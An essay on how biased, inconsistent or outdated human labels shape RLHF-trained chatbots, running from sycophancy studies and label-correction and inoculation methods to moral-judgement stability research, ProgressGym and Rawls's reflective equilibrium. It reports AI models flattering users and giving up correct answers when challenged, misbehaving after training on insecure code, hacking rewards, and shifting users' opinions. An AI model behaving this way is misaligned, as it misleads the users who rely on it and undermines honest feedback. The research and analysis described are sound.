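Sycophancy is the best-documented example. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, for instance by assuring a man who reads his partner's messages that he did nothing wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers.

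To see whether the labels encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the labellers' choices from these features. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Any single feature changed the chance that a labeller chose a response by at most about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful responses. Optimising against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

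Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a lean makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They consider pairs in which one response endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that labellers choose the endorsement. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a positive average means the reward model scores endorsements higher than corrections on average, and a little optimisation then makes the chatbot endorse false beliefs more often.

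Labellers can prefer endorsement in most pairs without producing this effect. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where endorsement is dangerous. They choose endorsement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are $(9 \times 0.405 - 4.595)/10 \approx -0.09$, because the strong preference against it in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences for it in the other nine.

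Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer. For each question they scored 64 responses that gave in to the user and 64 that did not. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that gave in scored higher on average. When they generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

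Agreeing with the user can be appropriate, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model rate how valid each user's claim was and how far each response agreed with it. They compared three datasets: Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site), HH-RLHF (choices by crowdworkers) and Community Alignment (choices by people in five countries). Each figure below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

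| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Labellers therefore don't all share this bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it depends on who labels, which examples they see and what the instructions ask for. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when people label responses to their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer responses that endorse it. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

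The results in the moral column are also less certain than those on factual questions, because a language model judged which moral claims were invalid, and its judgments are themselves moral labels. The grading system matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, but the researchers and the system could share a bias.

Working conditions are another possible source of shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer the untested hypothesis that labellers under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that give immediate and unconditional emotional validation. As an illustration, if a fifth of the labels came from people in this state, and it raised their preference for such responses by 15 percentage points, an overall preference of 50% would rise to 53%. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from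 content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot responses.

### Correcting labels with a trusted set

A trusted set can reveal a shared bias because it shows how the ordinary labels differ from the trusted ones. Suppose a language model labels 30% of 10,000 scenarios as morally wrong. Trusted people and the model then both label another 100 scenarios, and the people label 40% as wrong while the model labels 28% as wrong. The model seems to undercount wrong acts by 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 42%.

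This estimate is right on average but depends heavily on the 100 trusted labels. If the model and the trusted people disagree on 20 of them, the standard error of the 12-point correction is about 4 points. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the same kind of correction to each training update, and let the method accept some bias in return for less noise. With unlimited machine labels, the best weight on the correction is

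$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the bias, $n$ is the number of trusted labels and $S$ is the variance in the trusted labels that the machine labels do not explain. In the example $S$ is about 0.16, so a bias of 12 points gives a weight of 0.90, and a bias of 2 points gives 0.20. ABC-Align estimates the right balance during training.

In the hardest of Frankel and colleagues' main tests, 1% of the preference pairs kept their human labels, and the labels on the rest each had a 20% chance of being flipped. A reward model trained with ABC-Align chose the correct response in 77% of new pairs, compared with 70% for the best earlier method and 64% for training on the human labels alone. But the flips were random, so this result is little evidence of how well the method handles biases that labellers share.

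Another test used labels from smaller reward models that had real biases about style, with human labels for 5% of the pairs. Accuracy was 71% to 78%, compared with 66% for the human labels alone. The 71% result came from the labels of an untrained model, which agreed with people only half the time, no better than chance. A 5-point gain from such labels suggests that some of the improvement comes from something other than correcting bias.

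The number of trusted labels a developer needs depends on what the labels are for. Li and Cai study a simple linear learner that minimises squared error, and ask how much weight it should give each of $m$ labellers. Trusted labels are needed to estimate at most $m-1$ missing numbers (four for five labellers), however many features the learner uses. The expected loss from imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Li and Cai tested these results only on synthetic data.

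Weighting labellers differently does not remove an error that they all make equally. If every labeller's error includes the same part $h$, and the weights add up to 1, the weighted average also includes all of $h$. Weights can help if some labellers are more biased than others. Suppose slavery should score 9 out of 10 for wrongness, and one labeller gives it 5 while another gives it 1. Counting the first answer twice and subtracting the second gives $2 \times 5 - 1 = 9$. This works on other scenarios only if the second labeller's error is always twice the first's. Otherwise the developer needs enough trusted labels to learn the common error.

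The trusted labels also have to cover the topic on which labellers are biased. In the slaveholding society, one scenario in twenty is about slavery. Twenty trusted labels on randomly chosen scenarios would miss the topic 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. A developer who suspects a bias about slavery should therefore get trusted labels for scenarios on that topic. The correction will still be zero if the people who supply the trusted labels share the prejudice.

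### Correcting a known bias

A developer who knows which feature labellers overvalue can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues replace the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda A$ on prompts where the user holds a false belief, so that endorsing the belief costs $\lambda$. They choose the smallest penalty that stops training from making the chatbot more sycophantic than its starting model:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

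Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's endorsing and correcting responses. If every endorsement scores exactly 0.12 more than every correction, $\lambda$ is 0.12 and the penalty cancels the advantage.

The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A chatbot can endorse a view by leaving out objections, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes. Their formula also treats the starting model's rate of agreement as acceptable, although that model may already be sycophantic. They proved that the formula makes the smallest change that meets the condition, but did not test it in training.

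Knowing when to apply the penalty is even harder for moral questions. If a user says that owning another person is acceptable, the developer has to decide that this is false before penalising agreement with it. Penalising agreement with every moral claim would also discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction that also relies on naming the problem. They extended the reward model's input with a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Responses selected with this version were more truthful than those selected with the ordinary reward model.

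### Naming the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed examples but tells the model about the flaw while it trains on them. Suppose a developer has responses that give useful advice but also flatter the user. Ordinary training teaches both habits. The developer can instead add an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Agree with the user even when the user is wrong", and remove it after training. Because the instruction already makes flattering responses likely, training should do less to make the model flatter people in general.

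Training a model on computer code that contains security flaws can make it misbehave on unrelated questions too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment in which the training prompts described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model rarely misbehaved without that instruction, but it still readily misbehaved when told that it was evil, and to some degree when told that it writes insecure code.

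Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), points out that the developer must know about the flaw before training. In the slaveholding society, a developer could write a suitable instruction only after concluding that labels defending slavery were wrong. The best wording is also hard to predict, because instructions that produced sycophancy at similar rates differed greatly in how well they prevented it later. In early tests, the protection sometimes weakened with longer training, and some models became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

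Inoculation tends to work better when the instruction produces the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that some instructions often failed to produce it, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes later work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. It also describes other work which found that part of the benefit comes from using any fixed prompt during training, since the model may link everything it learns to that prompt.

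That link can suppress good habits along with bad ones. In the example, the model might give less useful advice once the developer removes the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes keeping a small set of clean examples without the instruction, so the model also learns the wanted behaviour under ordinary prompts. The developer then needs these trusted examples as well as a description of the flaw.

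## Telling a change of moral view from noise

Cleaning methods usually compare labels from different people, but one person can also give opposite answers to the same question on different days. Suppose a woman says on Monday that the only available kidney should go to patient A, and on Thursday that it should go to patient B, although nothing about the patients has changed. The dataset contains one A and one B whether she clicked the wrong button (a random slip), was tired or upset on one of the days (a passing influence), or thought about the case again and changed her mind.

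A developer who mistakes a change in her moral view for a labeling error may train a model on a view she has given up. If she mistakes an error for a change of view, she lets labels she gave after a bad night's sleep override a view she still holds.

### How repeated questions can separate the causes

Slips are as likely ten minutes apart as a week apart, so a researcher can measure them by asking the same question twice in one session. If the woman's slip rate is $e$, her two answers differ with probability $W = 2e(1-e)$. Between sessions, the answer she leans towards may also change, for whatever reason. If that happens with probability $c$, her answers from two different sessions differ with probability

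$$B = (1-c)W + c(1-W), \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{B-W}{1-2W}.$$

With a slip rate of 5%, $W$ is 9.5%. If 17.6% of her answers differ between sessions, $c$ is 10%. That 10% comes from circumstances or from a change of mind.

A third session helps to tell a change of view from noise. Suppose someone answered A and then B. If no change lasts, the order of the sessions makes no difference, so her third answer is equally likely to be A or B. If she changed her mind, it will usually be B. When clearly fewer than half of the people who switched go back to their first answer, some of the changes have probably lasted. More switching across longer gaps also suggests lasting change, because lasting changes add up over the years and moods do not.

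The method has limits. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which hides slips. Tiredness can build up within a session, and a stressful month can outlast the study.

### How often people contradict themselves

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing one person's death. In one, the only way to stop a runaway railroad car is to push a large man off a footbridge. They asked 288 people to rate each act on a seven-point scale, and again about a week later. On average, 14% of people switched sides on a given dilemma. The figure ranged from 8% to 20% across the six, and 46% of people never switched on any.

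Of these people, 241 rated the dilemmas a third time. Those who had switched sides on a dilemma had about five times the odds of switching again. Only about 19% of the switches came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict who switched. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most changes were not responses to reasons and that they generally did not last.

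The evidence that the changes did not last is weaker than it looks. Given overall switching rates of 14% and then 12%, fivefold odds of switching again imply that roughly a third of those who had switched went back. If no change had lasted, the figure should have been close to a half. Some changes may therefore have lasted, whether or not people had reasons for them.

Results over longer periods suggest that much of the inconsistency is short-lived. Rehren (2020, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*) analysed data from 127 people who had rated general moral statements three times. Depending on the type of statement, 13–20% of them switched sides over two and a half years, and 10–15% over the following year. If moral views drifted steadily, far more people should have switched in two and a half years than switched in a week on the dilemmas, although the people and questions were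 different.

Kidney choices are similarly unstable. Over ten sessions in two weeks, participants in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on controversial comparisons and about 1% of the time or less on uncontroversial ones. The paper's two studies had only 19 and 52 people in their analyses. The percentages also can't be compared directly with those for the dilemmas, because someone who departs from their usual answer 10% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 18% of the time.

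Wrong clicks probably explain little of this. In the larger study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Their answers were least stable when the two patients had similar scores, as estimated from each participant's own choices. Some participants may have been indifferent between such patients, in which case alternating between them is consistent with a stable view.

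### The study of 404 people

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger study in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025; published at the AAAI conference in 2026). They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

Each session had 60 comparisons between two fictional patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. In the two easiest of these six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

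For each repeated comparison, the study measures

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{number of times the person gave their more common answer}}{\text{number of times they saw the comparison}}.$$

The formula and the stated range of 0.5 to 1 both fit the share of a person's answers that match their more common one, although the paper's prose describes the measure as the share that deviate from it. On average, people gave their less common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often on harder comparisons.

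The design could have separated slips from changes between sessions, but Keswani and colleagues do not report the two separately. Their formula pools all the answers, so it can give the same score to very different people:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A, B | B, A | A, B | B, A | A, A | 0.6 |
| Second person | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | 0.6 |

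The first person wavers within sessions, while the second is consistent within each session and switches once, between sessions. We therefore can't tell from the 6–20% figure how much of the instability came from slips.

The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice, correcting for chance. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Models fitted to 60 answers can also make different predictions when the person hasn't changed. In the earlier ten-session study, models of a simulated person who always followed one rule made the same prediction only about 89% of the time.

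Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also came to rely on fewer features, from a more complex start |
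| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

The researchers split the groups at the median, so about half the participants count as unstable on each measure, however consistent people are overall. The evidence of shifting importance in the last group is also partly an artifact of the measure, because it comes from a running total of squared changes, which can only rise from session to session.

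AI models predicted the unstable group's choices less well. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, although that model made more errors for all four groups. Any cause of instability would raise the error rate, including random slips, which no model can predict.

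The timing of the errors is more informative. For three of the four sessions the researchers used for training, errors in the group that was unstable on both measures became more common as more time passed since training. A gradual change of view would produce this pattern, and so would growing boredom with the task, but slips at a constant rate would not.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because people's answers were less stable when they found a comparison difficult or used more features. But random error would also produce more reversals on close comparisons, where a small lapse can change the answer.

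### The earlier view, the later one or neither

Suppose the woman who switched from A to B considered all eight features at first, but by the fifth session looked only at how many years of life each patient would gain. Keswani and colleagues ask which of her views an AI system should follow.

The argument for using her earlier view is that she may have become tired and started looking at only one feature, which is a common way to save effort. A system that allocates kidneys should follow the choices she made when she considered all the features.

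The case for the later view is that people often work out what they prefer while choosing. After some 200 comparisons, she may have concluded that the other features shouldn't count, which would mean she gave her first answers before she had worked out her view.

If her view is still forming, a developer might follow neither judgement and keep asking until it settles. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give another reason to doubt both. Two incompatible judgements about the same case can't both be correct, and if nothing independent shows which is mistaken, neither deserves trust. They compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people.

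Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a compromise proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which people whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. This suits someone whose values really have changed, but with a tired labeller it would treat the effect of exhaustion on her labels as part of her values.

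Keswani and colleagues call changes legitimate if they come from causes such as reflection or experience, and illegitimate if they come from morally arbitrary causes such as fatigue. After a legitimate change, the new label is correct if the target is the labeller's own settled view, but it may be mistaken if the target is something else.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Result if the cause is really something else |
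|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Repeat the question and take the most common answer, or use a noise-robust loss | A real change of mind counts as an error until the new answers outnumber the old |
| Passing influences | Spread the questions over several days and record the conditions | Old and new views get mixed together |
| A real change of mind | Give recent labels more weight | The latest slip or mood has too much influence |

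Suppose each label counts half as much as the one from the next session, and a person answers A, A, A, B, B over five sessions. From oldest to newest, the weights are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. B gets 77% of the total weight, although only 40% of the answers were B. A developer wants this result if the person has changed her mind.

Suppose another person always favours A but slips in the last session, answering A, A, A, A, B. B gets 52% of the weight, so one slip outweighs four correct answers. The weighting also makes estimates less precise, because five labels weighted this way carry about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones. A slower decline in the weights would reduce both problems, but the model would take longer to follow a real change.

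The right remedy depends on the cause, which is often impossible to tell from choices alone. Let $v$ be the importance that the woman's moral view gives to waiting time, and let $c$ be how much her circumstances raise or lower it. Her choices depend only on the sum $v + c$. If that sum falls from 1.0 to 0.4, $v$ may have fallen by 0.6 because her view changed, or $c$ may have fallen by 0.6 because she was tired. Both explanations predict the same answer to every comparison, so asking more questions in the same session doesn't help.

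Information other than the choices themselves can help tell a change of view from tiredness. A researcher can randomly assign some people to shorter sessions, or retest them after a rest. If waiting time affects their choices again, tiredness is the more likely explanation. Keswani and colleagues also recommend asking people why they chose as they did. "I decided that past crimes shouldn't matter" suggests a change of mind, while "I stopped reading the whole list" does not. But in the study of sacrificial dilemmas, some people who said they had changed their minds had not changed any of their ratings.

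### Moral change over decades and centuries

Over longer periods, labels can become outdated because whole communities change their views, for instance about whether married women should work. If the dataset includes dates, a developer can choose which period to train on. Without dates, a model trained on texts from many decades may learn a mixture of norms that no community ever held.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to model this kind of change directly. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 on each century's texts. These models stand in for the people of each century. A questionnaire turns each model's answers into 19 numbers that describe its values. The researchers then set three tasks for an AI system that learns from these simulated people, one century at a time:

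- **Follow:** match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** come close to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** interact with simulated people whose values the system also influences, and move them towards those of later centuries.

One method extrapolates from past answers. Each question has two possible answers, recorded as +1 and −1. If the 18th-century model's preference is −1 and the 19th-century model's is +1, a straight line through the two points gives +3 for the 20th century. A preference can only be +1 or −1, so the method represents +3 by including that pair of answers three times in the training data. A more complex version fits a curve.

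The results were mixed. On the prediction task, where a perfect score is 45, the curved version did best with reinforcement learning, scoring 29.5 compared with 23.3 for simply following the current century. With DPO, simply following the current century did best, scoring 31.7. The straight-line version did not come first in any test. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

They also acknowledge that their models had limited ability to reflect historical values. One reason may be that Llama 3 had learned from modern text before they trained it on old texts. They had another modern language model clean the old texts and translate them into modern English, which could have introduced modern ideas. The texts are almost all in English.

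Newer projects try to keep modern ideas out by training models from scratch on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which learned only from texts written before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes the Ranke-4B models, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a larger model trained on English texts from before 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 is less reliable because the instruction doesn't always remove what the model knows about later events.

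A model of this kind could show which moral views were common in the writing of a period, but it doesn't measure moral progress. Even for the more modest use, *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them.

### Why a trend is not proof of improvement

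Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. But their progress scores reward closeness to the values of later centuries, which treats later views as better. That seems right for the abolition of slavery, one of their examples, but it is not true of every trend. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than two dozen states had followed by the early 1930s. Someone who extrapolated that trend would have predicted growing acceptance of forced sterilisation, and a system trained on the prediction would have endorsed the practice early.

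The argument from trend to improvement has a missing step:

1. The share of people who hold a view has risen.
2. If the trend continues, more people will hold it in future.
3. The view is therefore an improvement.

The second step is a forecast of opinion, which may be wrong. The third also needs a standard for judging the opinions. The trend doesn't provide one, because the same figures could describe a society correcting a mistake or making one. Moral change may usually have been for the better, but judging that it was already requires a standard other than the date of the change.

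Extrapolation also can't introduce new moral ideas. A trend fitted to answers about how masters should treat slaves may predict kinder treatment without addressing whether anyone should own people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that new concepts seem to have been a main source of moral progress, and suggest using AI to help with moral reasoning as well as to forecast opinion.

### Systems that change the views they learn from

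An AI system may also influence the people whose labels it learns from. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. They also cite a study in which short conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In the experiment with Reddit posts, some people changed their verdicts on everyday dilemmas just from seeing how others had voted.

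Tomašev and colleagues model a person whose values $V$ change while a personal assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of them. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate by a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap:

$$M \leftarrow M + \lambda(V - M).$$

The assistant also pulls the person towards that estimate with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls them with strength $w$ towards $E$, the values that best fit current conditions:

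$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V).$$

The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends. Without them, if conditions change at a steady speed $s$, the two rules imply that the person ends up behind by

$$E - V = \frac{s}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Without the assistant's influence, the lag is $s/w$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the lag is five times as large. The assistant learns the person's values accurately but slowly, so it keeps pulling the person back towards their old views. The person may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend systems that adapt as people's values change.

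Whether the lag is harmful depends on what people are adapting to. In the slaveholding society, $E$ might include acceptance of slavery, and an assistant that held an abolitionist to her earlier opposition to slavery would be protecting the better view. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that the values that fit current conditions are morally right, and they note that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

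A system can also create the trend it later learns from. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users think an act is wrong, and the chatbot, trained on the majority view, always calls it wrong. If its answers persuade a tenth of the remaining dissenters each year, 76% of users will think the act wrong after five years. New labels will then match the chatbot's answers more often, which could look like evidence that it was accurate. A developer who extrapolates the trend will train the next version on even stronger agreement.

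A developer can check for this by comparing users with a randomly chosen group who haven't used the chatbot. The difference would show how much the chatbot changed people's views, but not whether it gave them a good reason to change.

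## Which moral judgements deserve trust

Learning new facts about a case is a better reason to change a moral view than hearing a chatbot repeat the same opinion every day. Moral philosophers have long used such differences to decide which judgements to rely on. They call a judgement "considered" if the person made it under conditions that favour getting it right, such as being calm, informed and impartial. If these conditions do make judgements more reliable, a developer could use them to give less weight to bad labels without knowing the correct answers.

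### The judgements that Rawls sets aside

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) first defines a competent moral judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, is willing to reconsider, allows for their own prejudices and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He deliberately leaves the judge's moral opinions out of this definition because he wants to test moral principles against the decisions of competent judges. The test would be circular if only people who accepted the principles counted as competent.

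He then sets seven requirements for the judgements themselves:

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the decision | Fear distorts judgement |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | So does self-interest |
| The case is a real conflict, preferably an ordinary one | People have had a chance to think about familiar problems |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned | Without the facts, a just decision is a matter of luck |
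| The judge feels certain | Judgements that seem confused even to the person making them are less useful to study |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, then and later | Their disagreement is a reason for doubt |
| The judge does not consciously apply ethical principles | A judgement derived from a principle cannot test it |

Few moral labels would meet these requirements. The third excludes all hypothetical cases, including those about fictional kidney patients. Reddit voters judge real conflicts but usually hear only one side. The sixth requirement, like the agreement filter in ETHICS, leaves out disputed cases.

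In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls discards judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

The rule that excludes hesitant judgements is the most doubtful of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality but has little confidence in it. The rule would discard that attraction before the person could find arguments to support it. In the slaveholding society, it would keep a confident label of "acceptable" for slavery and delete a hesitant label of "wrong". *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues against preselecting judgements at all. A dataset can avoid the problem by keeping the unconfident labels and recording each labeller's confidence.

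### The ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth argues that an act is right if an ideal observer, who judges under perfectly favourable conditions, would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how the act affects everyone, has no special attachment to anyone involved, feels no distorting passion, is consistent and is otherwise a normal person. Rawls thinks favourable conditions make a judgement more likely to be correct, whereas Firth thinks the ideal observer's reaction is what makes a judgement correct, so a label is mistaken exactly when it differs from that reaction.

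No labeller knows everything, so the theory cannot provide a set of correct labels. It is a reason to give labellers more information, but partial information can be worse than none. Labellers who learn that a patient used to drink heavily, but not that he has been sober for ten years, may end up further from the verdict they would give if they knew both facts. Two ideal observers might also disagree, because normal people differ in temperament. If one cares more about equality and the other about the total years of life saved, the theory gives no single correct label.

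### Revising principles and judgements together

Rawls's conditions filter judgements one at a time. Reflective equilibrium, the method he developed from them, also tests judgements against principles:

1. Start with considered judgements about particular cases.
2. Look for principles that would produce and explain them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise whichever seems less credible on reflection.
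4. Consider rival principles, arguments and relevant facts, and keep revising until everything fits together.

Suppose a woman is advising a hospital on who should get kidneys. She thinks a heavy drinker should wait longer than someone who never drank, and an obese patient longer than a patient of normal weight. She explains both judgements with the principle that people who damaged their own health should wait longer. She then learns that the patient's obesity has a genetic cause. Her principle no longer supports her judgement about the obese patient, so she gives that judgement up.

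Next she considers a firefighter whose kidneys failed after she breathed toxic smoke while rescuing people. Her own choices damaged her health, but the woman is sure that the firefighter should not wait longer. This time she changes the principle, limiting it to people who took risks without a good reason. If a doctor then persuades her that hospitals should never penalise patients for their past, she will drop the principle and may change her mind about the drinker too.

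Rawls's 1951 paper already allowed a principle to overrule a judgement. His example is that people often blame others for traits they could not have changed. When someone points out a rule against such blame, many people accept the rule and withdraw their judgement. He thought it desirable, though not essential, to find out what caused the original mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias.

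### Whether biased judgements can correct one another

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a judgement is no reason to think it credible. If all the starting judgements are biased, making them consistent does not remove the bias. For example, a slaveholder could start with the judgement that slavery is acceptable, add the principle that some people are fit only to obey, and find the two consistent.

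Defenders reply that this objection is strongest against a narrow version of the method, which skips the fourth step and makes only minor changes to the starting judgements. In the wide version, the slaveholder must also consider rival principles, evidence about the abilities of the people he enslaves, and his own judgement that it would be wrong for others to enslave him. The philosopher Norman Daniels adds that a background theory should rest partly on judgements other than those it is meant to support. If the slaveholder's only reason for thinking that some people are fit to obey is that slavery is acceptable, his view of those people gives slavery no independent support.

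These checks make a prejudice harder to maintain but can't guarantee its removal. Thomas Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that someone can follow it conscientiously and still not be justified in the result. O'Neil defends it differently in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, arguing that Rawls relies on judgements shared by competent judges rather than on bare intuitions. However, those judges may still share a bias.

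### Debunking whole classes of intuition

A more sweeping objection is that some kinds of moral judgement have causes that make them worthless as evidence. Many people accept diverting a runaway railroad car onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, but object to pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when they considered close-up cases like the footbridge. Peter Singer argued from this in 2005:

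1. We object more strongly to pushing because our emotions evolved when people could kill one another only at close range.
2. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.
3. The difference in our reactions is therefore no evidence of a moral difference between the cases.

Greene later argued more generally that quick emotional reactions are useful for familiar problems but unreliable for unfamiliar ones.

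The second premise of Singer's argument is itself a moral judgement. The cases also differ in that pushing uses the man as a means of saving the others. People's reactions could reflect that difference even if the reactions have an evolutionary cause.

Guy Kahane argued in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that such arguments may undermine more judgements than their proponents intend. Evolution plausibly also explains why we think pain is bad, and Singer's utilitarianism depends on that judgement. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that evolution favours concern for relatives and allies, so it does not explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. Their reply defends the impartial part of utilitarianism, but the theory still needs a judgement about what is good for people.

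The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry notes that reflective equilibrium can accommodate debunking arguments by treating them as a consideration in the fourth step. Singer objects that a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon replies that the method still rules out accepting or rejecting a whole class of judgements in advance.

Debunking is most convincing when everyone agrees that some factor is irrelevant and an experiment shows that this factor changes people's answers. A developer can then discount the affected labels without first deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

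### How closely a theory should fit our intuitions

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead compares choosing a moral theory to drawing a curve through data points. If the measurements contain errors, a curve that passes through every point also fits the errors, which statisticians call overfitting. A smoother curve that misses some points will often predict new ones better. Similarly, the more error we expect in our intuitions about cases, the less a conflict with some of them should count against a theory.

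Suppose a principle fits all but one of a person's judgements, and adding an exception would make it fit that one too. If each judgement has an independent probability $e$ of being mistaken, the whole set of judgements is $(1-e)/e$ times as likely with the exception as without it. That ratio is 19 at an error rate of 5%, but only 2.3 at 30%. If the exception seems arbitrary enough to make the theory ten times less plausible beforehand, one such judgement would justify adding it at a 5% error rate, but it would take three such judgements at 30%, since $2.33^3 \approx 12.7$.

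In ethics, overfitting produces principles with a clause for every case, such as "never kill one person to save five, unless you use a switch and the one is on a side track". Rawls warned in 1951 that nothing is gained by having a separate principle for each case. He also wanted principles to settle new cases in ways that competent judges accept, much as a model is tested on examples outside its training data.

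In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Michael Huemer argues that we should rely less on our intuitions about cases, because emotion, culture and evolution may bias many of them. He puts more trust in formal principles, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But a theory can be too simple. "Always save the most lives" conflicts with most people's objection to pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others, and that objection may contain information that the theory ignores. Abstract principles can also seem plausible only because nobody has yet thought of a counterexample.

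Choosing simpler theories does not remove a bias that the judgements share. If someone wrongly dismisses animal suffering in 50 cases, the rule "animals don't count" is simple, fits all 50 judgements and will probably predict the next one.

### Whether the favoured conditions help

Nobody can directly measure how often considered judgements are mistaken, but researchers can test whether expertise or reflection makes people less sensitive to irrelevant factors, such as the order of the questions.

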